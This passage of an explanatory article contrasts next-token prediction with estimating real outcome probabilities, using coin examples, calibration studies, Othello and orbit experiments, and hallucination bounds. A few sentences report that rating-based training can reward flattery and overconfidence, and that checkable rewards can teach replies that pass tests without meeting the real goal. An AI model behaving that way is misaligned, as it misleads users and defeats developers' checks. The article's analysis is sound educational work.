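# Predicting Words and Predicting Outcomes: How a Language Model's Training Objective Differs from What Its Users Need to Know

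## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train in two phases. In the first, the model is trained only to predict how passages from an enormous body of writing continue. In the second, developers train it further on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, until it answers questions and follows instructions. People then ask it questions such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, whether an experiment will work, or how long a patient has to live. They want to know what is true or what will happen, but the first phase trains the model to predict what somebody wrote.

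A person who has had headaches for three weeks might ask a language model whether a brain tumour could be the cause. The model could be predicting what a writer would put next after a mention of three weeks of headaches, or what a scan of this person's head would show. Writers bring up tumours partly because readers fear them and because a headache that went away by itself makes a poor story, and these reasons have little to do with how often scans find a tumour.

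In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2008) compared how often web pages mention brain tumours alongside headaches with how likely a person with a headache is to have one. In a sample of 40 million web pages, they counted how often "headache" occurred together with each of three explanations. Brain tumours made up 3% of those mentions, caffeine withdrawal 29% and tension 68%. On the pages that a general search engine returned for "headache", the share for brain tumours rose to 26%. The yearly incidence of brain tumours in the United States was about 1 in 10,000 people, and White and Horvitz put the chance of a tumour, given only a headache, far below 3%. The percentages of mentions come from web pages, not from a language model's output, but language models learn from pages like these.

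The chance that a scan will show a brain tumour depends on who is scanned. Headache is the most common symptom of brain tumours in adults, and more than half of patients have it at diagnosis, according to *Verbal fluency as a quick and simple tool*. It also comes up in 4.4% of all primary care consultations, mostly for harmless reasons. In *Direct access CT for suspicion of brain tumour*, scans found a tumour in only 1.8% of patients whose doctors suspected one strongly enough to order a scan, though that is well above the rate in the general public.

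The text distribution is how often each continuation follows a given passage in the text a model is trained on. The event distribution is how often each outcome occurs in the world under given conditions.

### Tokens and the loss

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For any passage it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer text is the product of the steps,

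$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and to generate text a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

During training nobody has to grade the guesses, because the document already contains the right answer. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that fix its output) so that this probability rises. This is next-token prediction, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One takes the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like", then the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token and averages the results. A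 probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and a probability of 1 costs nothing. The average is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes the same formula with logarithms to base 2, which gives bits (a nat is about 1.44 of them), and each term is then the least number of bits that can encode the token for anyone who has the model. Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same achievement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, puts this process at the centre of modern AI: OpenAI's chief scientist holds that the other training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from it.

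The formula depends on the world only through x<sub>t</sub>, the token that some author wrote. A false sentence in the data counts as much as a true one of the same length.

It is easy to work out which probabilities make the loss as low as possible. Suppose a passage occurs many times in the data, and token *i* follows it in a fraction q<sub>i</sub> of cases. If the model gives token *i* the probability p<sub>i</sub>, its average loss after that passage is

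$$-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i \;=\; -\sum_i q_i\ln q_i \;+\; \sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum on the right measures how varied the writing is and does not depend on the model. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every p<sub>i</sub> equals q<sub>i</sub>. So the loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the text distribution, even if other probabilities would be closer to the truth.

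### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the people who watch it write about every heads but only about half of the tails. Out of 100 tosses they report 60 heads and 20 tails. Each report is true, and yet 75% of the reports are of heads. (Researchers speak of reporting bias when what people bother to write down misstates how often things happen.)

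A model that learns from these reports and puts probability *p* on heads has an average loss per report of

$$L(p)=-0.75\ln p-0.25\ln(1-p).$$

At *p* = 0.75, the average loss per report is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or about 0.562 nats. At the true figure, *p* = 0.60, it is 0.75 × 0.511 + 0.25 × 0.916, or about 0.612 nats. Because the loss is about 0.05 nats higher at the true figure, training moves the model away from it. If the same two values were scored against all the tosses, written up or not, the true figure would have the lower loss.

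| Probability given to heads | Loss per written report (75% heads) | Loss per actual toss (60% heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.727 |
| 0.60 | 0.612 | 0.673 |

More text of the same kind does not help. A model trained on a hundred reports might estimate 0.70 or 0.80 by luck, but one trained on a million will be very close to 0.75. A larger model has the same optimum. Raschka notes that the loss of OpenAI's base models, which the company measured on computer code, has kept falling up to the newest ones and tracks their perceived usefulness remarkably well. This makes sense because, in most writing, predicting the next word better requires a better grasp of the subject. In the coin example, however, the model with the lower loss gives a worse estimate.

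A model trained on text can still learn the true frequency of heads, because the loss depends on how well it predicts the next token *given the passage before it*. If the data also contain complete logs of every toss, in which 60% of tosses are heads, a model with a low loss will give heads a probability of 0.60 after the opening of such a log and 0.75 after the opening of an ordinary anecdote. Which figure a user gets depends on the prompt and on any later training.

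### Continuing a text, giving an answer, estimating a chance

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) also uses a biased coin to distinguish three targets that users of language models tend to confuse. The paper specifies only that the chance of heads is above one half, but the numbers just given fit its scheme.

The ideal output after "The coin landed on" depends on the task. A model that continues the text as writers do should match the text distribution and put 0.75 on heads. If the task is to call the next toss, with a point for each correct call, the best strategy is to call heads every time, so the model should put all of its probability on heads. If the task is to state the probability of the event, the model should report 0.60.

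If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that always calls heads is right most often, in 60% of cases. A model that matches the coin's frequency by calling heads at random 60% of the time is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of the time. If it calls heads 75% of the time, it is right 55% of the time. No single setting of the output probabilities can therefore both match the world's frequencies and give the most correct answers.

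The same difference appears in ordinary language. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that continues text should give "are" and "is" probabilities that roughly match how often each appears there in writing, mistakes included. If the model is instead asked which word is most likely to come next, it should answer "are" every time. Earlier researchers had expected the two sets of probabilities to agree and treated the gap between them as a shortcoming of the models. Wagner and Abend think the gap should be expected because the two tasks are different.

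The three targets sometimes coincide. According to Wagner and Abend, the probabilities of continuations match those of events only if the training text consists entirely of faithful reports and records each outcome as often as it happens. Observers break this condition when they leave out what seems obvious, lie, or see badly. Wording also causes problems because one event can be described in many ways. Someone has to add up the probabilities of "heads", "it came up heads" and the other descriptions, and it is unclear where "probably heads" belongs. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a related difficulty. A model divides a total probability of one over its whole vocabulary, so an acceptable word can get a small share merely because many other words would also do.

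Writers often guess at an outcome they have not seen, as doctors do before a test comes back. The frequency of their guesses then matches the true probability only if they know that probability and guess in proportion to it. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, they would have to guess heads in 60% of cases and tails in the other 40%. Few people would do that on purpose, since they would be wrong more often than if they always guessed heads. If half of the writers always guess heads and the other half guess it in 60% of cases, heads makes up 80% of the written guesses, even though every writer knows the true probability is 60%.

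The single best answer matches the event distribution only when the outcome is certain. All three targets therefore agree on settled facts that writers report correctly and consistently. After "Paris is the capital of", the usual continuation, the best answer and the truth are all "France". The targets differ when the outcome is uncertain or when writers are selective or mistaken, and all of these apply to a question about a headache.

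### What later training makes the target

A base model does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because the text resembles a list of quiz questions. Developers use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant, and each kind of post-training has its own target.

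Example answers come first. Developers collect instructions together with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The loss is still cross-entropy. In the notation of *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), it is the negative log-likelihood of the response *y* given the question *x*,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\Big],$$

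where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model. The target has moved from what writers in general put next to what the people who composed the examples would reply. If they reply "heads" to questions about the coin, the model learns to say heads. If they reply "60%", it learns to write that.

Training on human ratings uses a different method, in which people compare pairs of the model's own answers. In a common version, developers train a second model on those choices to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning to favor answers that the second model scores highly, using the score as a stand-in for raters' preferences. *What Broke & Why* notes that flattery and padding can earn undeservedly high scores. A confident tone may also raise them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, suggest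 that if raters prefer assured answers, this training may teach models to report more confidence than they should.

With checkable rewards, a program replaces the judge and tests whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code runs. The model learns to write replies that pass this test, even when passing it differs from meeting the real goal.

Both kinds of reinforcement learning maximise an expected reward, and the coin makes it plain what that does to probabilities. Let a program toss the coin and pay one point whenever the model has called it correctly. A model that calls heads with probability *s* earns on average

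$$0.6\,s+0.4\,(1-s)=0.4+0.2\,s,$$

which is largest at *s* = 1. The reward pushes the model to call heads always, and neither 0.60 nor 0.75 survives in its output probabilities. Wagner and Abend trace this to the fact that the reward attaches to single outputs and not to a distribution over them. In practice developers add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, so the push stops short of complete certainty. They could also ask the model to write down a probability and reward it under a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic loss used above, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. Then the best reply is "60%".

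The reward a developer can use depends on the questions. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's team used only programmatic checks at this stage, because every prompt in its data allowed an unambiguous one. This avoided the noise of a learned judge. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture, with programmatic checks for tasks that have an objective test and a learned judge for prompts without a clean correct answer. No program can check a reply about a three-week headache on the spot, because somebody would have to record what the scan later showed.

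### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration, one of two separate ways to judge probabilities, is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a model gives 70% to each of a hundred statements and about seventy turn out true, it is calibrated at that level. If only fifty do, it is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, which they compute by grouping answers of similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps.

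Discrimination is the ability to rank cases, giving higher risks to those who have the outcome than to those who do not. If ten of a hundred patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to examine. A model that gives 90% to the ten who are ill and 50% to the ninety who are well ranks them perfectly, but its average risk is 54% when the true rate is 10%, so taking its numbers at face value would needlessly alarm many healthy people.

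Selective writing can harm a model's calibration without harming its discrimination. If a second coin lands heads 30% of the time, and writers again skip half of the tails, heads makes up 75% of the reports on the 60% coin and 46% of those on the 30% coin. Both figures are too high, but they are in the right order, so a model that learned from the reports would discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If writers were more selective about the 30% coin and reported only one in ten of its tails, heads would make up 81% of its reports, and the order would be wrong too.

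Researchers measure ranking and calibration separately because one can improve without the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for CalibSFT, which fine-tunes models on expressions of confidence. When the researchers read confidence from the token probabilities, its ranking score rose from 83.6 to 87.7, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means every correct answer got more confidence than every wrong one. When they averaged stated confidence over repeated attempts, the expected calibration error fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points.

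### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

A user who wants to know the chance of an event, such as a coin landing heads, can use software with access to the model's internals to read the probability of the token "heads". The user can also ask the model for the chance and read the number it writes, which is called its stated probability.

Wagner and Abend argue for asking the model to state a probability instead of reading it from the token probabilities. An assistant trained to give the best answer should put nearly all of its token probability on its best guess, however uncertain that guess is, so the token probability tells the user little about the chance of being right. Many researchers have found that assistants' token probabilities are higher than their accuracy and have called this a failure of calibration. Wagner and Abend call that a category error, since there was no reason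 to expect the two to match. When the question asks for the probability itself, accuracy no longer conflicts with honesty about uncertainty, because the accurate reply is the probability. They add that a wrong stated probability comes from flaws in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training can improve, whereas developers would have to change the training data or the loss to remove a lean towards heads from the token probabilities.

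Michael and colleagues asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. One of the tests involves an event distribution. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%. The stated probabilities rose as the margin widened, but much less than the real ones did.

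Results in the life-table test differed greatly between kinds of model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, stated 53.5% on average, against a real 54.2%. The other models stated 66.5%, against a real 52.8%. This fits Wagner and Abend's view that better models will state better probabilities. Michael and colleagues point out that the life tables may have been in the training data, so the result shows less about how a model would do where no such table exists. The stated figures also reflect habits of human writing, since 91.4% of those from the models without extended reasoning were multiples of five.

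Direct comparisons have not settled which of the two sources of probability is better calibrated. For the three models on which Michael and colleagues could compare them, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated. But they warn that their prompts had the models reason in writing first, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token "C" is bound to get a high probability. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) favors token probabilities, which held steady under a proper evaluation while the stated figures did worse than before. It proposes combining the two by averaging over the digits that the model might have written in its stated figure, weighted by their token probabilities. Earlier studies also disagree, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which source does better can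 depend on how researchers measure, even when the answers stay the same. It seems safest to treat the two as different quantities, since most users see only what the model writes and, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses, a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in the other.

Wagner and Abend claim that the stated probability has the right target, not that present models state probabilities well. Whether it does have the right target depends on what the model has learned to do with the request. A stated probability is also text, and a model can learn to fill it in from other text. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points to an example in earlier work on Verbalized Sampling, a method in which a model lists several answers and writes a probability beside each. The researchers checked those probabilities against how often each answer, such as the name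 of an American state, occurs in a body of text. A model that did perfectly on that kind of test would state 0.75 for the coin.

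## Impossible events and planetary orbits: does predicting text require a model of the world?

The coin example separates the coin from the reports about it, but people wrote those reports because the coin landed. People write about what they have seen, done and measured, so a program that predicts their writing well enough might have to contain a working model of those things. If so, a program that predicted text better would also have a better model of the world.

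Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out this argument in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare a language model's training data to pictures from a camera. The "camera" is everything between the world and the data: what reaches the internet, how developers collect and filter it, and how software cuts it into tokens. To predict the pictures well, a model has to represent the scene, the camera, and something of what lies outside the frame, because that may affect later pictures. Given a passage, such a model infers which states of the world most likely produced it, then predicts the text those states would produce next. They think that modelling the author alone would not be enough, at least for a highly capable model, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings.

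In the coin example, the scene is the coin, and the camera includes the writers' habit of skipping half of the tails. A model that contained both parts could work out the share of heads in the reports and reach the lowest possible loss, but a model that stored only the number 0.75 would do just as well. Training on these reports alone therefore doesn't favor the richer model. Separating the two parts helps only when the data include text in which one changes without the other, such as complete logs of the tosses, or reports by people who skip fewer tails. Many kinds of people write about most subjects, and this variety is perhaps the best reason to expect a language model to learn about the subjects themselves as well as the reports.

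Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings closely, and things with less causal influence on the text more roughly, because each further detail improves the prediction of tokens by less. The incentive to learn a detail can become very weak. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely, and one word in a doctor's letter matches the true diagnosis in 90% of cases. A model with no information about the diagnosis gives each of the two possible words a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats on that word. A model with full information has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats, which is 0.368 nats less. If such a word turns up once in a million tokens, this information lowers the average loss over the whole text by less than 0.0000004 nats, even though the diagnosis may be almost all the patient cares about.

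There is also a limit on what a user can learn from such a predictor, however good it is. Hubinger and colleagues borrow the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing its picture in front of the camera, the camera's output stays the same, so a correct prediction of that output does not reveal the theft. Similarly, a user who prompts a language model gets back the text likely to accompany the prompt, and learns about the facts only to the extent that the writing reflects them.

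### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny that text prediction alone can lead to an understanding of language. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

between expressions E and the communicative intents I that people use them to convey. An intent concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A model trained only to predict text receives one half of each pair, the expression, and they argue that no quantity of expressions can supply the other half.

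Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well. When the woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

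A chatbot of 2026 would give her usable advice, but this does not refute the argument as stated, which covers only systems trained purely on text prediction. Developers have also trained chatbots on human ratings and often on images. Bender and Koller's concession about computer code seems more damaging. They first claim that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could not learn to run a program, since it never observes inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a particular input with the output the code should give. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to recognise these tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them, but they count this as partial grounding in addition to form. Ordinary writing contains many similar pairs, such as a procedure and its result in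 a laboratory report, or symptoms and what the doctors found in a case report. If these also count as grounding, hardly any large collection of text is pure form.

The missing link between words and things may also matter less to someone with a medical question than the octopus story suggests. Bender and Koller stress that the woman on the island makes sense of the octopus's replies herself. A patient likewise knows what a headache is, and needs the relations among the model's words to match the relations among real headaches, scans and tumours. Even a full grasp of meaning would not guarantee that match because, as Bender and Koller note, speakers can be mistaken or deceive.

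Bender and Koller also answer the objection that the octopus might keep up the pretence if it had enough text. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This leaves out the possibility that a predictor works out some of the hidden structure behind the messages and applies it to new ones. Researchers can look for this in a world small enough to know completely.

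### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and never a picture of the board or the rules. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

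On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

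They then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. To do this they trained a probe, a small program that learns to read some property from those activations. At the best layer, the probe got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes never got the error below 20%, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

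A network could hold such information without using it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unaltered. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also supports the view that language models can learn a system's rules and changing state from game records.

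So text prediction can produce a model of something that never appears in the text. But the conditions were close to ideal. Every record was complete and true, the rules never changed, and the board determined which moves were legal at every step.

Even here, the model may represent mainly what it needs to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks trained on Othello carry over to a new task. They randomly labelled board positions 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 examples, and checked how it labelled other positions, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the board guides what the network learns, games leading to the same board should get the same label, and different boards should often get different ones. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, a transformer, the usual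 design for language models, scored 0.70 at treating identical boards alike. It scored 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at separating different boards that allowed the same moves. When they trained another network to reconstruct the board, it often got the discs wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right.

That partial model was still useful. After further training, the transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the earlier training on game records.

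### Orbits without Newton's law

The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows a wider gap between prediction and explanation. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation that also applies beyond planetary orbits. To test whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun. They turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would not move.

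By Newton's law, the force between a sun and a planet with masses m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> at distance r is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force and gave it the true values for some points. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems. It returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m<sub>1</sub>)), in which distance plays no part.

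The test could be unfair because a planet's mass hardly affects its path and no predictor could infer it from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by providing two known force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

They also tried three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contains a great deal about gravity. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can fail to apply a relevant law even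 when that law appears in its training text.

In a follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the experiment presented the data. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts out unrelated to its neighbours, so the network has to learn from examples which positions lie close together. The original network had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers plain numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the past positions in training so that small errors would not build up.

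What the networks then learned depended on how much of the past they received. With 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force came out at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

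$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\,\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3},$$

where M is the mass of the sun, which Liu and colleagues kept fixed. If suns differed in mass, as they did in the original experiment, two positions would not reveal how strongly a particular sun pulls.

The networks that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favour Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, and the law appeared most clearly when the researchers removed the history needed to fit a curve. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian kind of model would work in situations unlike its training data, though they did not test this.

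### Laptops that buy teachers

For ordinary language, researchers can test whether a model gives higher probability to events that could plausibly happen. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. In 128 pairs, the swap usually made the event impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, it made the event only unlikely, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny". The researchers tested five models without post-training, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), and counted how often each gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

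The models chose correctly in 93% to 98% of the pairs with an impossible event, but in only 74% to 84% of those with an unlikely one. Human volunteers' ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100% of the impossible-event pairs and 95% of the unlikely-event pairs. The perfect score is partly a result of the study's method, because the researchers excluded volunteers who did not separate the possible events from the impossible ones. Larger models did better on unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion weights, still did worse than people. The test compares models with what people find plausible, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had correctly estimated how often the events really happen.

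In these pairs, the possible event is also the typical one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separated possibility from typicality with sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…". The ending "guest" is odd but possible, while "medication" is impossible but fits the topic. The study tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on 154 English pairs, and also tested the models trained on Mandarin on 57 Mandarin pairs. When the possible word was off topic and the impossible word was on topic, every model scored at or below chance. Size did not help, and in Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, performance on this comparison never rose above chance at any stage of training.

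This result is less strange if the probabilities describe text. Someone writing about a cure is far more likely to mention a medication than a guest, and a sentence's probability depends on both how likely the event is and how likely anyone is to describe it in those words. The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living being can do. For that kind, it shows that a model's sentence probabilities are a poor guide to what can happen, though the model may still distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

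Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in the activations. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as improbable and impossible, subtracted a network's activations for one sentence from its activations for the other, and averaged the differences across pairs. This gave a direction inside the network along which they could place new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion weights (the largest had 13 billion), these directions sorted sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. The advantage held for pairs designed to mislead, including some from the study that supplied Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences.

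The table gives examples from Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. Lepori and colleagues fitted both estimates to people's answers about other sentences, so the figures compare two ways of getting an estimate from the same model.

| Event | People who call it possible | Estimate from activations | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
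| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations distinguish cleaning a car from cleaning a cloud much as people do, but the sentence probabilities barely distinguish them. A model can therefore contain information about the world that its text probabilities obscure, and post-training might bring some of that information into its answers.

### How much good prediction implies

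Newer models have replaced all the models in the sentence tests and the three general models in the force test, so the scores may no longer hold. The gap that Kauf and colleagues found was smaller in larger models, and a current assistant would be unlikely to say, if asked directly, that a medication can discover a cure. The explanation for the results should last longer because it concerns the training objective, next-token prediction, which rewards a model for representing whatever changes the next token. Othello-GPT had to track the discs to predict legal moves, but it didn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a model could predict orbits as ellipses without representing the force that produces them.

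Predicting text well is therefore evidence that a language model has a model of the world, but mainly of the parts that affect what people write, in the situations they write about. It is much weaker evidence that the language model will correctly answer questions that text seldom settles. A language model that writes convincing case reports has probably learned a good deal about disease, since the course of an illness shapes most of such a report. To find out whether it has also learned how often a three-week headache is caused by a tumour, someone has to compare its estimates with scan results.

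## Birthdays and other rare facts: errors that follow from too little text

In the coin example, the model's estimate was wrong because writers left out half of the tails. A base model can also get a fact wrong when every sentence in its training data is true, because too little of the data covers that fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

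Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues explain why next-token prediction produces them and why later training fails to remove them. Their argument holds even if the training data contain no falsehoods, though real data do contain some, including widely repeated ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of this work, published in *Nature*.

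### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can also be used to judge statements by accepting any whose probability is above some threshold. They prove that if these judgments are often wrong, a calibrated model must also generate many errors.

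Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. The text distribution q gives no probability to errors, because the training text is assumed to be true. The model's distribution is p, and its error rate, err, is the chance that a statement it generates is in E. To test the judge, one draws half of the statements from q and half evenly from E. The judge accepts a statement if p gives it more than 1/|E|. If err<sub>judge</sub> is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

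$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the text.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the valid statements the judge wrongly rejects make up a share *m* of the text, they make up *m*/2 of the test. A calibrated model also assigns a total probability of about *m* to everything below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

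For a person whose birthday never appears in the training data, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no other clue gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err<sub>judge</sub> is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

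Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, so the judge makes few errors and the bound is close to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no algorithm could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

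A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because writers usually follow "was born on" with a date. Next-token training works against this miscalibration. If the total probability of the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss, so a model at the lowest loss has a δ near zero.

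### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how often questions will concern birthdays missing from a model's training data, even though nobody can list those birthdays. Alan Turing devised the method, which estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

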